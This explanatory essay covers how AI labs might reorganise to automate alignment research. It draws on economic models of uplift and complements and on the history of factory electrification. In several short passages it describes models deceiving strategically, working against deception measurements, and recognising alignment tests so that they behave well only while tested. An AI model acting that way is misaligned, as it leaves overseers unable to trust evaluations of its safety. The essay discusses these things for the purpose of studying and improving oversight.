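# The organizational changes AI labs need before AI can usefully automate alignment research

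## Alignment research, its automation, and what an organizational complement is

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to find out whether they do. In a typical project, researchers might train a language model to stop telling users things it has reason to believe are false, or build a test to detect such statements. In automated alignment research, AI agents do a substantial part of this work, from running experiments to choosing what to study. An agent here is a language model that works through a long task in many steps, writing and running programs and reading the results.

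AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models, plan to give AI agents a growing share of their alignment research. More research will not necessarily make models safer, because someone still has to pick the problems, check the results and act on them. Procedures that suit a few dozen human researchers may work badly when agents produce results by the hundred. The changes a lab would have to make to its procedures, tools, checks and staff depend partly on economics and partly on how alignment research works.

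### Where the plan came from

Jan Leike, a machine-learning researcher then at OpenAI, proposed in 2022 that people build an AI system trustworthy enough and good enough at research to speed up alignment work, then use its results to align a more capable successor. That way, people would not have to solve all of alignment themselves. He favoured this plan partly because alignment teams had more promising projects than people to pursue them, and automation would let an organization turn money and computing power into research. He also assumed that people find it easier to recognize a good alignment idea than to come up with one, and much of the later disagreement about the plan is over whether that is true.

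OpenAI turned the proposal into a programme in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist. The team was to have four years and a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Its goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which OpenAI would then scale up with vast amounts of computing power. The team planned to train this researcher with help from other AI systems wherever people could not judge its work unaided, and to test the whole procedure on deliberately misaligned models.

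In an interview that month, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike expected agents to take over one type of task from everyone on the team, then another, instead of replacing employees one by one. He distinguished ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as implementing experiments, running them and looking at the results, from decisions specific to alignment, such as which experiments would improve human oversight of AI systems. He thought general progress in AI would automate the engineering, so alignment teams should work on automating the decisions.

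Leike (2026) reported in *Alignment is not solved* that by January 2026, Anthropic, his new employer, was using its model Claude to write almost all its research code and do most of the reading of transcripts of model behaviour. He still named research taste, the sense of which questions and results matter, as a possible bottleneck.

### One project, from question to release

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a project to reduce deception, part of a trial in which agents reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models. The stages of such a project differ in how easily anyone can tell good work from bad. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task crisp if it has clear criteria of success, so that experts agree on whether it has been done, and fuzzy if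 competent experts may disagree. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are crisp tasks. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. The troublesome fuzzy tasks are the hard-to-supervise ones, on which human judgement of the result is systematically flawed.

Choosing a research question is a fuzzy task. Chen and colleagues took deception to mean that a model, under pressure, states something it privately knows to be false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. A lab could reasonably choose to study either. Flattery and similar habits show up in behaviour, so a team can measure them and train them away, whereas a model that deceives strategically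 might work against the measurement itself. A project on falsehoods told under pressure is therefore more likely to succeed, but strategic deception is the worse danger, and no experiment settles which one a lab should spend the next three months on.

The team then needs to measure deception. Smith and colleagues point out that testing a detector of strategic deception requires examples that researchers can confidently label deceptive or honest, and such a label is a claim about what the model believes and wants. A dog that whines at the door and then goes out to play has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens doors. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned to produce those answers without intending to deceive. Language models also take on roles readily, so a model that lies in a fictional scenario may simply be following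 instructions. Smith and colleagues take an example of this problem from MASK, a public benchmark (a standard set of test problems with a scoring rule) that Chen and colleagues name as a measure of deception. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its answers elsewhere may be honest. If researchers count falsehoods instead of deceptive acts, they no longer need to establish intent, but they still need to establish what the model believes. Making deception measurable is therefore also a fuzzy task, and in part hard to supervise.

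Chen and colleagues reduced the dependence on any one test by using several. For each kind of misbehaviour they selected three to five benchmarks from different sources, and the agents tried to raise a combined score. On a single benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the model's result before the new training. The combined score is the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, so a method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall. For example, a method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.33.

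Writing the code and running the experiments are the crisp stages. A method in this trial is a program that retrains a small model (for deception, Google's Gemma-2-2B) in about half an hour on one processor. The program either runs or fails, and a reader can compare the code with the agent's description of it. Even these stages require small judgements. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a test file scheming_test.py and so reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, and a human reviewer may not think to look for it.

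A method may score better because it improves the model's behaviour or because it happens to suit the tests. To tell which, researchers use a held-out benchmark, a test that they hide from whoever is developing the method. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They tried the chosen deception method on a model 4.5 times as large and tested it with Petri, a tool that uses one AI system to probe another over several turns of simulated conversation. Petri gave fully independent evidence about the method, which the held-out score no longer did because they had used it to choose the method. Comparing scores is clear-cut, but the doubt from the earlier stage about whether the scores measure deception remains, and another benchmark of the same sort would not remove it.

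Last, the lab must decide what the result means for a model that it is about to release. One deception score is not enough for that decision, so the lab combines many pieces of evidence into an overall safety assessment, a judgement of how likely the model is to be safe enough to use. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks and audits only approximate behaviour in real use, and that they did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. How much to discount the evidence for such gaps is a fuzzy judgement, which Bowkis and colleagues count among those that are hard to supervise. In most sciences, a wrong judgement tends to come to light when somebody builds on it, but a lab that wrongly judges a dangerous model safe may learn of the mistake only after release.

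### Pipeline automation and research automation

A lab can hand agents more or less of this project. Pipeline automation means automating a process that people designed. For example, a team works out how to write one good test scenario for deception, and agents then write ten thousand. Research automation means automating the research itself, including the choice of ideas, so an agent might conclude that falsehoods told under pressure are the wrong thing to measure and propose something else. The trial by Chen and colleagues falls in between, since people chose the kinds of misbehaviour and the benchmarks while agents thought up the training methods.

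Bowkis and colleagues sketch how the division of labour might shift as automation proceeds. Applied to the deception project, their sketch looks roughly like this:

| Stage | Kind of task | Early in automation | Late in automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | Fuzzy | People | Agents propose; people steer and allocate resources |
| Make it measurable | Fuzzy, partly hard to supervise | People set the measure; agents build test environments | Agents also invent measures |
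| Write the code | Crisp, with small judgement calls | Agents | Agents |
| Run the experiments | Crisp | Agents | Agents |
| Check the result | Crisp in the numbers, fuzzy in their meaning | Agents run tests; people judge how far the results carry over | Agents run and interpret tests; people review the output |
| Decide what it means for release | Fuzzy and hard to supervise | People | Agents increasingly draft the assessment; people evaluate it |

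Late in the process, people relate to agents roughly as a funding body relates to the researchers it funds. This job consists almost entirely of fuzzy judgements and differs from the one most alignment researchers do now.

### Speed uplift and value uplift

Uplift is the factor by which AI raises a person's or a lab's output. Speed uplift measures the time AI saves on tasks, and value uplift measures the value of what people produce. The two differ because people change what they work on when some tasks take less time. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, gives the example of an engineer who takes an hour to write either a document or a pull request (a proposed change to a program), and writes four of each in an eight-hour day. When AI halves the time a pull request takes, she writes four documents and eight pull requests a day.

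With AI, her old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, a speed uplift of 1.33. Her new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a speed uplift of 1.5. If the value of a day is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, it has risen from 4 to about 5.7, a value uplift of 1.41. Under METR's assumptions, value uplift lies between the two speed uplifts, which move further apart as the time savings become more uneven. If AI instead cut a pull request from five hours to one, speed uplift would be 1.67 on the old tasks and 3 on the new ones, and value uplift would be 2.24.

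The engineer's position in that range depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. When it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and extra pull requests are worth little without the documents to go with them. (The square-root formula has an elasticity of exactly 1.) METR's ordering also rests on the strong assumption that people know how much AI helps with each task and arrange their time accordingly.

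The difference between speed uplift and value uplift matters when asking researchers how much AI helps them. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found a median self-reported uplift of 3 for speed but only 1.4 to 2 for value, and thought even the value figures might be too high. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but that the project hardly needed. Similarly, a lab whose agents run ten times as many deception experiments has a large speed uplift, but its value uplift depends on whether anyone can tell which results should change a release decision.

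### Organizational complements

An organizational complement is a process, tool, check or skill that makes a new technology more valuable and becomes more valuable itself once the technology is in place. Suppose a restaurant buys a large freezer. The freezer adds little if the cooks still make every sauce fresh each evening. It becomes more useful when they cook sauces in bulk on Mondays, and cooking in bulk makes sense only because they have the freezer. This mutual dependence distinguishes a complement from an ordinary improvement such as better chairs, which guests would like just as much without the freezer.

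Cooking in bulk is process redesign, which changes who does what and in what order. In a lab, process redesign could mean that researchers run fewer experiments themselves and spend the time writing well-defined problems for agents. The restaurant also needs tooling, such as stackable containers. For agents, the main piece of tooling is the harness, the software that gives an agent tools, memory, rules, compute limits and a way to have its work scored. The harness in the deception project included a shared forum where five agents working in parallel could read one another's results and reuse the code.

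A lab's verification pipeline is the sequence of automatic and human checks that a result passes before the lab relies on it. It serves the same purpose as the date labels and temperature log that keep a restaurant from serving spoiled food. Chen and colleagues had AI monitors read the code of each method before training began. Each agent also had to submit a description of its method before seeing any score, so that it could not fit the explanation to the outcome. Staff skills matter too. For example, a researcher has to notice when a rising benchmark score no longer indicates less deception.

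Firms have to spend time and money on complements before they get anything back. The hours that the cooks spend on new recipes appear in the restaurant's accounts as wages, although the restaurant will use the recipes for years. Economists use the term intangible capital for lasting assets that are mostly recorded as costs, such as redesigned processes, trained staff and in-house software. While a firm builds these assets, its measured productivity can fall, because people are spending hours on work that doesn't yet produce anything to sell. Productivity rises later, once the new ways of working produce results. Economists call this fall and later rise the productivity J-curve.

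People disagree about how much of this applies to alignment research, and in particular about whether capable models would lead to useful alignment work by themselves or only after the lab has changed. Leike says that decisions of taste take up only a small fraction of the time his field spends on research, so automating the engineering alone would free a great deal of effort. This is one reason to expect that little besides capable models is needed. Others hold that institutions are the bottleneck. If capable models are enough, a lab that keeps its old procedures should still produce a greater amount of sound safety work with each new model. If the lab has to change first, two labs with the same model should benefit from it to very different degrees, depending on how they have organized the work.

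## Economic models of why speeding up one part of research is not enough

Suppose an alignment project takes a team 100 hours: 40 of coding, 20 of checking results and 40 of other work, such as choosing the question and writing up the answer. An AI agent that makes coding ten times faster cuts the 40 hours of coding to 4, so the project takes 64 hours and the team can finish 1.56 times as many projects. If the team instead checks results twice as fast, the project takes 90 hours and output rises by a factor of 1.11. With both changes, the project takes 54 hours and output rises by a factor of 1.85.

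Faster checking saves ten hours whether or not the team uses the coding agent. Those ten hours are a tenth of the original project but nearly a sixth of the 64-hour one, so faster checking adds 0.11 to the output of a team that codes by hand and 0.29 to the output of a team with the agent. Similarly, the agent adds 0.56 if checking is slow and 0.74 if it is fast.

Even if coding took no time at all, the project would still take 60 hours, so no coding agent could raise output by more than a factor of 1.67. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Once coding is ten times faster, eliminating the remaining coding time would save only another 4 hours, whereas faster checking would save 10. These figures assume that an agent's code takes no longer to check than a person's. If checking took 30 hours instead of 20, the project would take 74 hours with the agent, and if checking took 56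 hours, the agent would save no time.

### A formal definition of complements

Faster coding and faster checking are complements. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, used the idea to explain why companies elsewhere often failed when they copied single practices from successful Japanese firms. On their definition, a group of activities are complements if doing more of some of them raises the return to doing more of the others. For the two changes in the example, this means:

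f(fast coding only) − f(neither) ≤ f(both) − f(fast checking only)

Here f is the team's output. The left side is what fast coding adds when checking is slow (0.56), and the right side is what it adds when checking is fast (0.74). A function that satisfies this inequality for every pair of choices is called supermodular. Rearranging the terms shows that fast checking also adds at least as much when coding is fast as when it is slow, so complementarity is always mutual. The two changes together therefore add at least as much as the sum of their separate gains. In the example, they add 0.85 together, while their separate gains sum to 0.67.

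The definition requires only that people can rank options as more or less of something. It therefore applies to all-or-nothing choices that have no price, such as whether a second person must approve each result.

A change that helps when combined with others can slow a project down by itself. Suppose the agent writes so much code that checking takes 60 hours instead of 20, and the project takes 104 hours instead of 100. Suppose also that the team could set up an automatic checker, which takes 12 hours per project and halves the checking that people do. On a project with hand-written code, the checker saves 10 hours but takes 12, for a total of 102. With both changes, the project takes 86 hours. A team that tries either one alone gets slower and has good reason to go back to its old ways.

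Milgrom and Roberts think many reforms fail because an organization that cannot change everything at once may do worse after the first changes, and its managers may give up before making the last ones. This explanation is a little too convenient, since anyone can excuse a failed reform by calling it incomplete. Milgrom and Roberts also warn that an analyst who compares only two options may miss a third that changes the answer. For example, a team might tell its AI agent to write less code.

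Their theory also predicts that when one activity becomes cheaper, an organization should do more of all its activities if they are complements. It will gain more from the lower cost if it can adjust the other activities too. A lab that acquires a better coding agent would then have reason to spend more on checking.

### When one kind of work can replace another

The 100-hour project is rigid, because each project needs the same 20 hours of checking and 40 of other work however cheap code becomes. Researchers often have some choice. If code is cheap, they might run a large experiment to settle a question that they would otherwise have spent a week thinking about. Economists describe such choices with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The most common is the Cobb-Douglas function:

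Y = C^β × W^(1−β)

Y is research output, C the amount of code, W the amount of all other work, and β the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. The elasticity of substitution between code and other work is fixed at 1. The constant-elasticity function lets it take other values, written σ:

Y = [β × C^ρ + (1−β) × W^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

If AI makes coding g times faster and researchers then divide their time as well as possible, output rises by the factor

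U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

which becomes g^β at an elasticity of 1. At an elasticity of 0 the formula reproduces the 100-hour project, in which coding took 40% of the time. Other elasticities give very different answers:

| Elasticity | Output if coding is ten times faster | Output if coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.89 | 2.78 |
| 1 | 2.51 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.60 | No limit |

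The rest of the work eventually limits what faster coding can achieve only if the elasticity is below 1. Faster checking can still help when the elasticity is 1 or more. If checking enters the formula in the same way as coding, each speedup makes the other more valuable at any elasticity below 2. At exactly 2, their gains add up. Above 2, each speedup is worth less when the other is present, because researchers can move their time to whichever activity AI has made fastest.

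### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a note for METR, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated the researcher uplift this implies. An uplift of 2 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything twice as fast.

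Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps only with coding, and that a line of code is as useful as before. If AI multiplies the amount of code by M, the Cobb-Douglas function gives an uplift of M^β. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

Changing the elasticity hardly affects this result, although it mattered a great deal in the table above. The reason is that Kwa starts from how much code people wrote, whereas the table starts from how fast they wrote it. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers with fast agents will spend less time coding. For them to have written eight times as much code anyway, coding must have become extremely fast, and the time this frees for other work raises output considerably. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend nearly all their time on it, so a much smaller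 speedup is enough to explain the extra code. Kwa calculates the following values:

| Elasticity | Implied speedup of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The two effects cancel this neatly only because the increase happens to be about eightfold. For elasticities near 1, the change in the logarithm of uplift is approximately

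β(1−β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ−1)

The term in square brackets is zero when M is e² (about 7.4) and only 0.08 when M is 8. If code had increased fourfold instead, raising the elasticity by 1 would lower the uplift by roughly 10%.

The share of time that researchers used to spend coding makes a bigger difference. Eight times as much code gives an uplift of 2.3 if that share was 40%, as in the 100-hour project, and 2 if it was a third. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, but says the true share is quite uncertain.

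The calculation is also evidence against strict bottlenecks like the one in the 100-hour project. If the elasticity were 0, code would be useful only in fixed proportion to other work. A researcher who used to spend half the day on other work could at most double that work, even if coding took no time, so they could use at most twice as much code, and an eightfold increase would be impossible. Kwa also thinks that coding has probably become less than 23 times faster and that contributors still spend more than 17% of their time on it, which would put the elasticity at 0.5 or above.

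This is a problem for the view that nothing speeds up until everything does. However, the objection assumes that researchers write code only when it is worth their time. A researcher held up by a strict bottleneck may still let agents write code all afternoon, and a count of merged lines would not show whether that code was worth writing.

### How the uplift could be lower

AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their code changes were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use it. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by the middle estimate of 1.83 would reduce it to about 4.4-fold.

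AI may also help most with less important code. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and start from the observation that agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. Kwa allows for this by assuming that AI speeds up high-stakes code much less than low-stakes code. If coding time used to be split evenly between the two, the eightfold increase would correspond to a speedup of 22.6 for low-stakes code and 2.8 for high-stakes code, and researcher uplift would be 2.49. Other plausible divisions give an uplift between 2.33 and 2.66. Adding the correction for longer code lowers the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08.

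Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. In late 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code, output per contributor was 2.5 times its old level, so the later rise to 8 times must have come mostly from something else.

Much of the new code may also be barely useful. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) uses the term "Cadillac task" for low-value work that people do only because AI has made it easy. Kwa has seen colleagues redo a project's entire statistical analysis as a single sanity check. The model partly accounts for such work by making each extra line of code worth less than the one before, but it assumes that people stop when the next line is no longer worth their time. They may keep going because writing code with AI is fun.

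The note gives Kwa's opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. It appeared in METR's *Notes*, a series METR describes as rough updates and speculation. One colleague, Nate Rush, finds a twofold uplift plausible but objects to drawing so strong a conclusion from a single number. Rush points out that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it is nearly worthless, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6.

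Other estimates also cast doubt on the eightfold figure. A 2026 forecast by the AI Futures Project, a group that predicts the pace of AI development, used a median estimate that AI doubled coding speed. At that speed, a researcher who went from coding half the day to coding all day could write only four times as much code. So either coding has become much more than twice as fast at Anthropic, or many of the new lines are worth less than the old ones. After weighing these doubts, Kwa gives a central estimate of about 2.5 for researcher uplift.

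### Why the lab speeds up less than its researchers

Experiments need computing power as well as people. A researcher who can design three experiments in the time that one used to take still needs processors to run them. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), proposed the following rough formula for research and development (R&D) in AI:

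speed of R&D = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power for experiments)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, Kwa's researcher uplift of 2.83 makes R&D only 1.77 times faster. Doubling the speed of R&D would take an uplift of about 3.5. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and finds values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, which would give a speedup of 1.37 to 2.07. He also estimates that about a third of AI progress comes from using more computing power to train models, which faster researchers do not affect. On that assumption, making R&D 1.77 times faster makes overall AI progress about 1.5 times faster.

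In April 2026, Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that researcher uplift at Anthropic was about 1.55. At that uplift, his formula gives an R&D speed of only 1.27.

The formula is another Cobb-Douglas function, so it assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, but the two versions of their model gave conflicting answers. The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes the research group Epoch AI, which said it knew of no good estimate and gave, for comparison, a figure of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing.

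The elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power matters little for the speedups that people discussed in 2026, but a great deal for larger ones. If the two inputs have equal weight, a 2.83-fold increase in labour makes R&D 1.68 times faster at an elasticity of 1 and 1.59 times faster at 0.7. At 0.7, extra labour could never raise output more than about fivefold without more computing power.

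Alignment research may depend less on computing power than AI research in general. In Chen and colleagues' project on deception, one processor was enough to test a method. Tests on a lab's largest models need far more, and nobody has worked out how much the field as a whole depends on computing power.

These formulas also treat agents as if they made the existing researchers faster. In practice, a lab that runs a hundred agents side by side has something closer to a hundred extra researchers, which Greenblatt considers much less useful than the same increase in speed. Trammell (2026) explains one reason in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A factory can make twice as many shoes by doubling all its inputs and doing everything twice, but when two research teams do the same work, they make the same discovery, and the second copy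 is nearly worthless. The gain from more agents therefore depends on how well a lab can divide a problem among them and combine their results. Trammell says models of technological development have left this out.

### The productivity J-curve

The calculations so far compare a lab before AI with a lab that has already adjusted to it, so they leave out the cost of adjusting. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models this cost for general purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which spread through the whole economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions.

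Measured productivity dips at first because statisticians count the staff and equipment that a firm uses to build intangible capital as inputs, but mostly leave the new software and procedures out of its output. They also do not count the software and procedures as capital, so the firm seems more productive than it is once these help to produce goods. Factories took about a generation to reach this later stage with electricity.

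The 2018 working-paper version gives a formula for the size of the error. True productivity growth exceeds measured growth by the product of three quantities:

(hidden investment per dollar of visible investment) × (visible investment as a share of output) × (growth rate of investment − growth rate of the capital stock)

Suppose firms make four dollars of hidden investment for every dollar they spend on equipment, and equipment spending is 2% of output. If investment is growing 20 percentage points faster than the stock of capital, measured productivity growth is too low by 1.6 percentage points a year. Once investment grows more slowly than the stock, measured growth is too high. When the two grow at the same rate, measured growth is correct, even though firms are still making hidden investments.

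To estimate the hidden part, the economists compared what investors think a firm is worth with the assets in its accounts. If each dollar of recorded computer equipment goes with several dollars of stock-market value, they attribute the difference to hidden assets and the costs of adjustment. Applying this method to computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. (Productivity here means output relative to labour and capital combined.)

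This estimate depends on investors valuing firms correctly. A monopoly, or a firm whose shares are in a bubble, would also appear to own many hidden assets. The figure covers several decades of computing and does not predict how large the effect of AI will be. The model also assumes that hidden investments are worth what firms pay for them, so a manager in the middle of a dip cannot use it to judge whether a reorganization will succeed. Measured productivity falls by the same amount whether the reorganization is going to succeed or fail.

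### A safety team that builds evaluations

A hypothetical safety team of ten finishes 20 checked results a month. For six months, four of them build evaluations instead of doing studies. They write held-out tests and scripts that score agents' work, and teach their colleagues to interpret the scores. The other six finish 12 results a month. After that, all ten go back to doing studies, and with the new evaluations they finish 26 a month.

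| Period | People doing studies | Results per month | Results per team member | Output including evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 20 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Months 1 to 6 | 6 | 12 | 1.2 | 20 |
| From month 7 | 10 | 26 | 2.6 | 26 |

A manager who counts only results will see productivity fall by 40%. But if the evaluations are worth the 48 results that the team gave up to build them, its total output has not fallen. From month 7, productivity is 30% higher than at the start. The manager may credit a new model that arrived that month, although the six extra results a month come from the earlier work on evaluations. By the end of month 14, these extra results make up for the 48 the team gave up.

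It gets that far only if the evaluations remain useful. Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor reported in METR's *Notes* in November 2026 that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of alignment from tests of capability, often because the test environment looks fake. A model that recognizes an alignment test may behave well only during the test. If the team's evaluations stopped working after six months of use, the team would recover only 36 of the 48 results. If better agents produced twice as many results that needed scoring, the same scripts would save about twice as much time.

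A lab would have to judge directly how much the evaluations improved its results. It cannot use the economists' method to find out whether they were worth building, because a safety team has no share price.

### What nobody has estimated for alignment research

All the results above follow from assumed shares and elasticities, and there are no estimates of either for alignment research. The shares alone can change which investment a lab should make first. Suppose the 100-hour project involved 20 hours of coding and 40 of checking, instead of 40 and 20. Doubling the speed of checking would then reduce the project to 80 hours, while making coding ten times faster would reduce it only to 82. A project on strategic deception may well divide its hours more like this than like the original example, because it is hard to say what counts as evidence of deception.

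Published estimates for the wider economy have a related weakness. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that Anthropic's chatbot Claude raises productivity by about 17%, because people use it for 11% of tasks and it cuts the time for those by 80% (0.11 × ln 5 is about 0.17). METR objects that each of these tasks is a group of different jobs, and people probably bring Claude the ones it does fastest. A fivefold speedup on those jobs could add almost nothing to the value of the whole group. A lab could make the same mistake if it measured how much time agents save on the "evaluation" jobs they are given and assumed that the saving applied to all its evaluation work.

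Most models of AI research were also built to answer a different question. METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), for example, describes models meant to help forecast whether AI capabilities will accelerate. Models with that purpose can reasonably treat research output as one quantity that only goes up. But in alignment research, an unsound result can be worse than none if a lab relies on it when deciding to release a model. A team could halve its checking time by checking badly, and in the 100-hour example this would look the same as a real improvement.

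The models are still useful for finding claims that cannot both be true, such as a twofold speedup of coding and eight times as much equally useful code. They also suggest what a lab should record. Kwa notes that if Anthropic measured how its researchers now divide their time, it could narrow down the elasticity between coding and other work. A large shift away from coding would mean that the two are complements, and a shift towards it would mean that they are substitutes. To find out whether faster coding and better checking reinforce each other, a lab would have to compare teams with only faster coding, only better checking, both, and neither, and have someone outside those teams judge whether their results are sound.

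## Evidence from firms that adopted electricity and computers

Economists have compared firms that bought the same kind of machine, mostly electric motors or computers, but organized their work around it differently. The best-known case is American manufacturing between the 1880s and 1930, when factories replaced steam engines with electric motors. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that electricity did little for productivity until manufacturers had rebuilt their factories around it, and that computers might be following a similar course. His *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000) restated the argument and answered some of its critics.

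### From the steam engine to a motor on each machine

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts hung from the ceilings, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the drawbacks. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order in which the work was done. The shafts turned all day even when only a few machines were running, and a fault in the engine or a shaft could stop a room or the whole factory.

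Factories probably began driving machinery with electricity in 1883. At first, manufacturers put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895, a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, ran 1,200 looms from one motor in its basement. The motor let the mill use power from a dam upriver, but the looms still ran off the old shafts. Cheaper power alone could not cut production costs much, since fuel was only about 0.5% to 3% of them.

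In the 1890s, some manufacturers divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft. This arrangement, called group drive, let them put machines that did related work together and switch off groups they weren't using. They typically burned 20% to 25% less coal.

A few manufacturers went further and put a separate motor on every machine, an arrangement called unit drive. It took five to seven times as much motor capacity, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, whereas the machines in a group seldom all ran at full power at once. But it eliminated the shafts, so manufacturers could arrange machines in the order in which material passed through them, move one without stopping the others, and run cranes overhead.

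In 1901, the engineering professor F. B. Crocker summarized reports from manufacturers who had switched to driving their machinery with electric motors. Output had often risen by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. The manufacturers made these estimates themselves, and those with disappointing results had less reason to report them. Still, the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts and belts.

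The last step was a factory designed for unit drive. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe single-storey buildings where material moved quickly from one machine to the next. These buildings were lighter than the old ones because the walls did not have to hold up shafts. Scrapping a serviceable steam-age plant to get one rarely paid, so many firms waited until the 1920s, when conditions for investment were good and utilities were selling electricity much more cheaply than before the First World War. According to Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, the total capacity of motors running on purchased electricity rose from 1.7 million horsepower in 1909 to 21.8 million in 1929. Toolmakers had to change too. In 1904, an engineer was still calling for machine tools designed from the start to run on a motor.

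Figures from Devine, with David's estimate of the electric share for 1889, show how long output per hour took to respond:

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving machinery | Growth in output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 0.5% | 27% |
| 1899 | Under 5% | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 14% |
| 1919 | 53% | 12% |
| 1929 | 78% | 72% |

Electric motors supplied more than half of factory power before productivity growth picked up. David points out that this delay is partly mathematical, because a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after its adoption passes 50%. But he also found that the productivity surge of the 1920s was strongly associated with unit drive, not just with the use of electricity.

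### Other explanations for the delay

The workforce changed in the 1920s as well as the factories, and David and Wright count this as a second cause. Mass immigration from Europe stopped with the First World War, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright think that better workers and better factories reinforced each other, but national totals cannot show how much each contributed.

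Records of individual factories allow a closer comparison. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, studied 714 cotton mills in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, a period in which the share of mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Mills with electricity were 12% more productive than the others. (Damron uses total factor productivity, which measures output relative to all the main inputs together, here workers, spindles and horsepower.)

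Well-run mills may have been both more productive and quicker to adopt electricity. To account for this, Damron compared each mill with itself before and after the switch, relative to mills that did not switch, and still found a gain of 9%. Lasting differences in management therefore explain only a small part of the gap. But if a mill hired a better manager in the year it bought its motors, the estimate would still include the manager's effect.

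Extra machinery and power accounted for little of the rise in output per worker. After the switch, the mills did not run more night shifts or turn their cotton into more valuable products. The records contain no floor plans, so Damron concludes by elimination that the mills must have arranged their machines better. Mills that ran entirely on electricity also had a much larger advantage in output per worker than mills that combined it with steam or water, as David's account would predict. However, this comparison does not account for the possibility that the fully electric mills were already better run.

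A 9% gain is also small compared with the productivity growth of the 1920s. If every factory gained 9% from switching to electricity, the rise in electricity's share from 53% to 78% would have raised manufacturing productivity by only about 2%. David and Wright cite an estimate of 76% for the decade. Nearly all of that growth must have come from factories that already had motors and now used them better, from new factories, or from causes that had little to do with electricity.

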